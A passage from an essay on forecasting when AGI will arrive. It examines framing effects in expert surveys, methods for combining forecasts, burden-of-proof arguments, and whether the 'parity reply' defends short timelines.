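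In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues took part in a survey by AI Impacts, about 15% of those it contacted. AI Impacts randomly chose which questions each researcher saw. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines, and to leave aside jobs such as jury service, where being human matters in itself.

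An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The two dates ought to be close. In fact they have been decades apart in every published survey. The 2016 figures come from the first survey's report, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017):

| Survey | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
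| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 the one about occupations, so chance can't explain a gap this large.

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half the participants gave the chance that AI would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40. The other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For all tasks, people who gave years put the 50% chance 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

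*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) sets out the unprocessed answers, where the two effects are easiest to see together. Among people who gave years, the median date for a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks was 2043, twenty years after the survey. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance by 2043 was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations. Someone quoting AI researchers on the next twenty years can therefore choose between 50%, 30% and 2%.

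Part of this gap may come from something other than framing. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answered the question about occupations after considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then naming a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably give a later date. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

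Bad drafting is an unlikely explanation because, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, its staff had tested the questions on people who talked through their reasoning aloud. A better explanation may be that most participants had no settled view. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, and anyone who works out a date during a survey will rely on whatever the question brings to mind. If so, people who have spent years on their forecasts, such as Kokotajlo and Erdil, should be less sensitive to wording, though nobody has tested this.

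People who cite the survey mostly give the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited it and found that seven gave a date for full automation. All seven gave the figure for tasks, and only one also gave the figure for occupations. Ord's essay on broad timelines for Forethought also shows only the forecasts for tasks. Leaving out the later date is a hidden choice that favours short timelines, because readers see "AI researchers say 2047" without learning that another group in the same survey said 2116 about nearly the same thing.

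The wording of the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys matters too, even though everyone on its panel answers the same question. Its median expert date of 2050 for AGI applies only if AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). Experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. They were also predicting when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could come some time after AGI itself.

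Another of the institute's questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what share of the panel would then choose each as the best description. The institute at first mistakenly reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, and corrected this after titotal pointed out the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that progress will be slow, but expects only 70% of the panel to call it slow even then. If nobody would call it slow when progress was faster, the forecaster should answer 63%. The institute maintains that its main findings stand. A separate critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), argues that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI by 2030, which leaves people who expect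 much less without a scenario that fits their forecast.

### What forecasters can do about it

The simplest response is to average the forecasts from different framings. Adamczewski gives equal weight to the answers about tasks and occupations and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining the forecasts keeps readers from picking whichever result they prefer, but the average depends on which framings are included. For the cube factory, averaging the answers for edge and volume gives 31%. Adding the answer for face area gives 29%, and adding higher and higher powers of the edge brings the average as close to zero as we like. The problem gives no reason to stop at any particular power. The method of averaging also matters. Adamczewski used the median of people's forecasts where earlier analyses had used the mean, and reports that this changes the results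 a lot and that he has very low confidence it is an improvement.

Forecasters could instead give a range of probabilities, an approach philosophers call imprecise probability. Someone who accepts all three rows of the table about waits and paces would then put the chance of AGI within ten years at 9% to 91%. This is more honest than choosing one row without saying so. But to avoid favouring any starting point, the range has to include every probability between 0 and 1, and then evidence can't narrow it. However strongly a piece of evidence favours AGI within ten years, some starting probabilities are so low that they stay near zero afterwards. Forecasters who want to learn from evidence therefore have to exclude the extreme starting points, and deciding which ones count as extreme is the kind of choice the range was meant to avoid.

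Forecasters could instead use the framing that best matches what causes progress. Jaynes defended one answer to Bertrand's puzzle this way. If someone throws straws at a circle from far enough away that its exact position and size make no difference to where they land, the chance is 1/2. This physical process rules out the other two answers. Likewise, if workers at the cube factory set a dial marked in edge lengths, we have a reason to think in terms of edges.

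The AI Futures Project had a similar reason for adding its method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now prefer this method to time horizons, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite one would be enough. The speed-up is closer to what they want to predict.

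However, people disagree about the causes too. Erdil thinks computing power limits progress, while Benson-Tilsen thinks ideas do. And even if we knew that compute drives progress, we still wouldn't know how much of it AGI needs. Appealing to causes still seems the best available response, because we can look for evidence about what drives AI progress, whereas a bare preference for years over factors of ten gives us nothing to investigate.

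The last option is to give no probabilities. Norton's argument makes this reasonable for someone who really knows nothing. But people have to make decisions whose results depend on when AGI arrives, so someone who declines to forecast may end up relying on a hidden assumption instead of a stated one. A funder who turns down an eight-year research programme because AGI might come first is relying on some view of how likely that is, and so is a funder who pays for it. AI Impacts defends its surveys by arguing that policies already depend on guesses about the future, and that the alternative to asking researchers is often an unacknowledged guess by whoever makes the policy.

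### When evidence outweighs the framing

Different starting points matter less as people see more of the same evidence. Suppose two people want to know what share of the factory's cubes have edges of 1 centimetre or less. One starts from 1/2, based on edge length, and the other from 1/8, based on volume. Each gives that guess as much weight as eight measured cubes. If they measure ten cubes and find three small ones, their estimates become (4 + 3)/18, or 39%, and (1 + 3)/18, or 22%. After 1,000 cubes, 300 of them small, the estimates are 30.2% and 29.9%.

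David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this in 1962. If two people agree on which events have no chance of happening and see the same endless stream of evidence, their predictions will almost certainly converge, though the theorem sets no limit on how long that takes.

AGI will arrive only once, so forecasters can't measure a thousand examples. They have to use indirect evidence, which brings their forecasts together only if they agree about what it shows. If the two extreme forecasters from the earlier table, at 9% and 91%, both see something they agree is ten times likelier when AGI is less than ten years away, they move to 50% and 99%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength moves them to 91% and 99.9%. But Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagreed about whether the same experiment on language models was evidence of creativity at all, and forecasts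 won't converge however many results like that accumulate.

The record of real forecasts is mixed. Forethought's essay notes that after 2023 Kokotajlo's forecast for remote work moved later and Erdil's moved earlier, as we would expect if both were responding to the same evidence. Kokotajlo has since moved back towards earlier dates. Lifland and colleagues all settled on 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher after METR's November estimate, but they work together and share a model, so their agreement is weak evidence that outsiders would reach the same date.

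In AI Impacts' surveys, new evidence changed forecasts without closing the gap between framings. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the expected wait for all tasks fell from 38 years to 24 and the wait for all occupations fell from 142 years to 93, both drops of a little over a third. People who saw different questions seem to have reacted to the news in much the same way, but the wait for occupations remained almost four times as long as the wait for tasks (3.7 times in 2022 and 3.9 times in 2023). If the gap comes from how people understand the questions, news about AI may never close it.

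We can also judge a framing by its predictions about the next year or two. Suppose we give two framings equal weight, and then something happens that had a 60% chance under one and a 10% chance under the other. The first should now have six times the weight of the second, or about 86% of the total. This partly answers the objection to averaging, because even if the initial weights are arbitrary, we can adjust them as results come in.

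Some forecasts can already be scored. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI had done both mathematical tasks by 2026, so whatever sense of difficulty led to that ordering deserves less trust.

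Forecasters can be much more accurate on some measures than on others. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters' combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. Based on that one year, someone who forecasts AGI from revenue has less reason to trust their sense of the trend than someone who uses benchmarks.

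A calendar-time prior is much harder to score, because its only near-term prediction is that AGI probably won't arrive, which nearly every other forecast shares. It could look accurate until the year AGI appeared. Forecasts based on compute or time horizons can fail much sooner, as Cotra's growth rates and the S-curves did, and people can then correct them. But these tests are weak evidence about how much progress AGI still requires, so a framing that has predicted the past two years well deserves much more trust about 2028 than about 2050.

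Without waiting to score their forecasts, we can reject some framings, such as one that counts every year since 5000 BC as an equal attempt at AGI.

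## Does the reply clear the short-timeline argument?

People who give the parity reply seldom set it out in full. A typical version came up in an online exchange where one person objected that calling forecasts of AGI in 20 or more years "long" made a contested view look like the consensus. The other answered that calling ten years "short" did the same for the opposite view, so if one label was unfair, both were. They agreed to drop both words and use numbers.

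That was only a dispute about labels. Defenders of short timelines use the same reasoning about assumptions, where more depends on it:

1. Critics condemn forecasts that rest on undefended assumptions.
2. Long forecasts rest on undefended assumptions.
3. They do so to the same degree as short forecasts.
4. So the criticism gives no reason to prefer long forecasts to short ones.

The conclusion is modest. It would still hold if every forecast of AGI, short or long, were worthless.

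### Are the premises true?

Critics say something like the first premise. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a forum post, complains that a forecasting model has "many hidden, likely biased assumptions", and that made-up numbers are still made up after going through a model. Benson-Tilsen objects to a "hidden assumption" in the usual case for AGI soon. Both are objections to arguments. An argument with an undefended premise doesn't support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true, so to "condemn" a forecast can only mean to say that it lacks support.

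"Likely biased" is a separate charge. Undefended assumptions that err in both directions partly cancel out, but if they all favour early dates, the whole forecast is too early. To answer this charge, a defender has to show that the assumptions in long forecasts favour late dates, not just count them.

Many long forecasts do rest on undefended assumptions. For instance, people who say that several ideas are missing seldom say how many. But some critics offer no long forecast, and others are attacking a much stronger claim than the one the reply defends. In the debate with Demski, Benson-Tilsen argued against confidence that AGI is near because people working to reduce the risk from AI seemed to be putting too much of their effort into plans that help only if it comes within ten years. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance this decade could agree with all of that.

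The weakest premise is that both sides depend equally on hidden assumptions, because nobody has a scale for measuring that dependence. Halving one fixed number in the original model behind *AI 2027* doubled the longest possible wait on one branch, and cutting Erdil's assumed slowdown to a third more than halved his wait. Erdil's date moved by more years, but the two waits changed by similar proportions. Either side can also make itself look better by comparing its own best forecast with the other's worst.

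The reply doesn't need this premise. It can rest instead on the claim that nobody has shown that short forecasts depend on undefended assumptions more than long ones do. If that is right, the criticism as it stands gives no reason to prefer long forecasts. This version is easier to defend, but critics could refute it by comparing particular forecasts and showing that the short ones do depend more on such assumptions.

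### Equally good or equally bad

No forecast of AGI has strong evidence for every influential assumption. If we require that evidence, the criticism succeeds against both sides and leaves no forecast worth using. If we decide the requirement is too strict, both sides can keep their forecasts because the criticism fails against each.

Dropping the standard and applying it to both sides are equally even-handed, but the results are very different. If we drop it, someone who gives AGI a 40% chance within ten years keeps that figure. If we apply it, they have to give up the 40%, and their critic has to give up the 5% that was meant to replace it. People who make the parity reply usually want to keep their forecasts, but their premises are just as consistent with both sides having to give theirs up.

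A more useful standard is to require support for each assumption in proportion to how far it moves the date. The criticism can then weaken some forecasts more than others, and a forecaster can lose some confidence without losing all of it. But this means examining forecasts one at a time, which a general argument about parity can't replace.

### What an opponent's fault can show

Suppose Anna points out that Ben had no reason to end his range at a hundred years. She is right, but she still has no reason to end her own at twelve factors of ten. If people doubted her 83% only because Ben's 10% looked more sensible, her point removes that reason for doubt without giving them a reason to believe her.

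The reply is more effective as a complaint about double standards. In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), Scott Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who taught that nobody can step into the same river twice, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Heraclitus tells ranchers that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cow he took isn't the one they bought. Yet he expects the bank to return his money. Alexander objects to people who use such a theory only to take other people's cows, not to those who hold it consistently.

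His other example is a "Science Czar" who reviews research on the minimum wage. When economists find that it helps the economy, the Czar asks for stronger statistical significance, then for a randomised trial, and then worries about unpublished trials. Each demand is reasonable. But the Czar then declares the question settled by a statistically insignificant trend in six Ohio restaurants, because that trend suggests the minimum wage hurts the economy.

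People can easily do the same thing with timelines. Some people reject METR's trend because its tasks are too tidy to represent real work. If they then cite a low score on another tidy test to show that AGI is far off, they are applying a double standard. So is anyone who won't extend a trend in AI without knowing its cause, but assumes that the world economy will keep growing at about 3% a year because it has done so for decades.

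Defenders of short timelines can make the same mistake. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, gives little weight to a survey in which economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050 even if AI advanced rapidly. One of his reasons is that they probably hadn't thought much about how AI would affect growth. This reason is fair, provided he also discounts surveys that favour early dates, since few of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed had thought extensively about timelines either.

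A charge of double standards can also be wrong. In the discussion of *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, one person noted that critics object to the lack of peer review in the case for short timelines, although many peer-reviewed findings have failed to replicate. The critic answered that peer review only removes the worst papers and the real test is whether other researchers criticise a study, repeat it and build on it. That test applies equally to evidence for long timelines. Asking the critic to state it was still useful, because both sides could then use it.

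Even a justified charge of bias doesn't make the criticized evidence stronger. The Czar was right that the first study was weak, and it is still weak after we learn that the Czar is biased. The bias is only a reason to ignore the Czar's verdict on which side has the better evidence.

Asking more of one side is sometimes justified too. In a later essay, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander says if there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he suspects it doesn't, because most things don't. We can reasonably ask more of the drug's supporters than of its doubters. Critics who ask more of people who defend short timelines need a similar reason to think AGI within ten years was unlikely to begin with.

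### Who has the burden of proof?

Holden Karnofsky tried to find such a reason. He noticed that people often respond to forecasts of transformative AI this century by saying that such a wild claim needs very good arguments. He thinks they usually have in mind a simple view that makes the claim seem very unlikely. If a founder says that their startup will be the next Google, the simple view is that hardly any startups are. That view supplies a prior, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to move from the prior to the claim.

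This lets us put numbers on the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). Evidence multiplies those odds by the number of times likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false. The chance of AGI within ten years then depends on the starting point as follows:

| Starting chance | Strength of evidence to reach 10% | To reach 50% |
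|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 times likelier | 999 times |
| 1% | 11 times | 99 times |
| 2.6% (Davidson's formula, calendar years) | 4 times | 37 times |
| 11% (Davidson's formula, fourfold compute growth) | None needed | 8 times |

A 10% chance is an extraordinary claim if the prior is 0.1%, but not if it is 2.6%. The dispute about the burden of proof is therefore mostly about the prior, which depends on how the question is framed.

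Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century in history at 15% to 30%. He also considered much lower priors. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, so the chance that any given one is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. But he argued that this century isn't a random draw, since, for example, the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all of earlier history.

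For AI itself, Karnofsky started from Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036. His own estimate for transformative AI by that date was a little over 10%. Evidence that is only 1.3 times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't would raise 8% to 10%, so he concluded that the burden of proof wasn't heavy. He also distrusted any rule that rejects claims just because they sound wild, since people living in the most important century would then be sure to miss it.

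Some sceptics start from a much lower probability. One argued that out of all possible decades, each has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence. If the probability is spread evenly, the next decade gets less than 1% only if the range is longer than a thousand years, which the sceptic assumed without defending. The sceptic also treated all decades alike, and a philosopher on the other side replied that superintelligence is more likely in decades when AI has already surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts take further rapid progress seriously.

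The sceptic answered by citing Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, might do. The field seemed to be advancing quickly, yet the first general-purpose electronic computer, ENIAC, wasn't built until 1945. The philosopher replied that people in 1843 should still have thought rapid progress more likely than in an average decade, even if they were 99% sure of hitting an obstacle. This is right, but it helps the case for short timelines very little, because a decade can be far more likely than average to produce AGI and still have only a 1% chance of doing so.

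Schubert argues that very long timelines require the growth in AI companies' revenue to slow dramatically, and that people who expect this "have the burden of proof". In response to talk of a bubble, he says that investors may well overvalue AI, but that people who use it every day are less likely to be wrong about its value. Yarrow Bouchard objected in the comments that revenue would also grow fast if AI were useful for many narrow purposes and AGI were far away.

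Sceptics ask us to assume that AGI will continue not to exist, and Schubert similarly asks us to assume that revenue will continue to grow. Both can happen for a few years, but eventually one has to stop, and saying who has the burden of proof doesn't tell us which.

People also mistake a lack of proof that AGI is near for evidence that it is far off. AGI might be near even if nobody has proved it. If someone's estimate is low and the arguments haven't changed it, they must have started with a low estimate, so they need to defend that starting point.

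### Burdens of proof and decisions

A burden of proof makes more sense as a rule for decisions. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears it because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Since the rule affects the verdict and not the juror's estimate of guilt, a juror can think the defendant is 70% likely to be guilty and still vote to acquit.

In the same way, the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile depends on what it costs and what it would save. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if AGI arrives within ten years. It is worth buying when the chance of AGI arriving by then is above 1/50, or 2%. A very expensive precaution might not be worth buying even at 30%. A government could therefore demand strong evidence before taking drastic measures and much weaker evidence before taking cheap ones, without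 changing its estimate of when AGI will arrive.

Defenders of short timelines often add that doing nothing is also a decision that relies on a forecast. Critics have a good answer, which is that a charity doesn't have to act on weak evidence about AI, because it can spend the money on something with well-measured benefits, such as preventing disease.

But strong evidence that a benefit exists doesn't show that it is the larger one. An investment that almost certainly returns between 1% and 2% is safer than one that returns between 0% and 10%, yet most people would expect the second to earn more. Critics can reply that people who choose among uncertain projects tend to pick those whose benefits they have overestimated, so they should lower their estimates. That is right, but how much they lower them matters, and comparing the lowered estimate with the alternative still requires a probability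 that AGI will come soon.

### Does uncertainty make AI safe to ignore?

Some critics never give a probability. Alexander says they commit the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to reason that because "we have no idea what will happen", "it will be fine". He says people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, concluding that AGI must be far away because no one knew when it would arrive.

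*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, who was writing about whether AI might destroy humanity. Cowen argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, and that extinction is "a distant possibility", like every other future. He concluded that we should press ahead. Alexander, who put the risk at 33%, asked whether "distant" meant 33%, 5% or 1%. A reader can't tell, so the phrase sounds open-minded while still suggesting there is no need to worry.

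A more defensible version of Cowen's view would be that when nobody can predict the results of a technology, we should follow a policy that has worked before, and accepting new technologies has mostly worked. But that depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases we compare AI to. Alexander points out that none of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. He also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these classes requires an argument, which an appeal to uncertainty doesn't provide.

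The reply that long timelines rest on hidden assumptions as much as short ones doesn't apply to a critic who gives no date and draws no conclusion from the uncertainty, because that critic has made no long forecast. But a critic who gives no date and still says that nobody needs to prepare is making a forecast, or at least putting an upper limit on the chance that preparation will matter.

In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says he thinks "we don't know" is the best short summary of when AGI will arrive, but worries that a minister who hears it will feel free to assume any date in the credible range. He compares governments to a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava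 in case there is time to finish them. Ord thinks some of his colleagues are too confident of short timelines, but that governments make the bigger mistake by paying too little attention to them.

Uncertainty doesn't justify an alarming number either. Alexander says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. For dates, this fails in the same way as the principle of indifference. AGI within ten years and AGI within twenty would both get 50%, which leaves no probability that AGI arrives between years ten and twenty. So going from "we have no idea when" to "there is a substantial chance soon" is the same mistake in reverse, unless the number is based on something other than ignorance.

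### How little weight a short forecast needs

Suppose we have two framings that we can't choose between. One gives AGI a 40% chance within ten years and the other gives it 5%. If the first gets a weight of *w*, the overall chance is

40%*w* + 5%(1 − *w*).

Equal weights give a 22.5% overall chance of AGI within ten years. The chance stays below 10% only if *w* is less than 5/35, or about 14%, which means being at least 86% confident in the more sceptical framing.

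Giving one side's framing a weight of 86% takes a lot of confidence when the framings are this hard to judge. Before the debate, Demski's median date for superintelligence was decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away after conversations with Kokotajlo. Someone in that position can hardly be so confident in one side's framing.

A critic has two good answers. One is that the 40% is itself in dispute. If it depends on undefended assumptions, we should lower it before we average anything, and perhaps the 5% is too high as well:

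| Higher framing gives | Most weight it can have if the other gives 5% | If the other gives 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 23% |
| 30% | 20% | 31% |
| 20% | 33% | 47% |
| 15% | 50% | 64% |

*Weights that keep the overall chance of AGI within ten years below 10%.*

If closer examination lowers the 40% to 15%, a critic can give both framings equal weight and still end up at 10%. So the criticism of hidden assumptions matters as long as the critic uses it to work out a better number, since saying that the 40% is unsupported doesn't show that the right figure is 15%.

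The critic's other answer is that there are more than two framings. If six sceptical framings give 5% and one other gives 40%, the average is 10%, and adding a seventh sceptical framing lowers it further.

The trouble with this is that anyone can make up more framings. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. If we listed 99 harmless possibilities like these, added the possibility that the aliens kill us, and treated all 100 as equally likely, we would conclude that the chance of being killed is only 1%. That figure would depend only on how long we kept adding to the list.

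Framings of AI progress have the same problem. Counting calendar years from 1950 is almost the same as counting them from 1956, so the two should share one weight. If five of the seven sceptical framings are variations on calendar counting, the seven count as only three, and the average rises to about 14%. Defenders of short timelines likewise can't count the AI Futures Project's three overlapping methods as three separate reasons to expect AGI soon.

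The weights also change as predictions succeed or fail. A critic who gives the 40% framing a weight of only 10% starts with an overall chance of 8.5%, but one event that was six times as likely under that framing as under the sceptical one raises the overall chance to 19%. A critic can stay below 10% for long only if the sceptical framing's predictions remain at least roughly as good as the other's.

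### Almost certain, substantial or almost none

The parity reply does not support the claim that AGI is almost certain within ten years, so Benson-Tilsen's criticism of confident short timelines still stands. If one framing gives a 40% chance and another gives 5%, no weighted average of the two exceeds 40%. Even if the higher framing gave 95%, it would need a weight of 94% to bring the overall chance to 90%. In February 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI comparable to a country full of highly intelligent people would almost certainly exist by 2030. To support a claim like that, a forecaster needs to know roughly how far AI has to go and how fast it is progressing, and must rule out nearly every obstacle that could cause a long delay. Finding an undefended assumption in someone else's long forecast does not establish any of this.

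The reply is most useful for defending the claim that AGI has a substantial chance of arriving within ten years. That claim allows that AGI may take much longer, so a critic can't refute it by showing that a long wait is plausible. The critic has to argue that the chance is below about 10%, which requires a sceptical framing and a lot of confidence in it. Defenders can point to undefended assumptions in long forecasts to show that few people have good grounds for that confidence.

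But the reply doesn't justify the 40%. That estimate needs evidence about AI, such as the growth of computing power or of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and some reason to think that those trends can lead to AGI. Without such evidence, the defender would have shown that the critic's 5% was unsupported but would have no supported estimate to replace it.

The reply is very strong against the claim that AGI has almost no chance of arriving within ten years, because that claim is a confident forecast too. When one framing gives a 40% chance and the other gives 0.1%, the overall chance stays below 1% only if the first has a weight of no more than about 2%. One sceptic has put the chance of AGI in the near future at well under 0.1%, and claims to be more than 95% sure of this. Suppose the sceptic is exactly 95% sure, and that the chance would be 10% if they were wrong. The remaining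 5% of doubt then adds 0.5 percentage points to the overall chance, which is five times the sceptic's upper limit of 0.1%.
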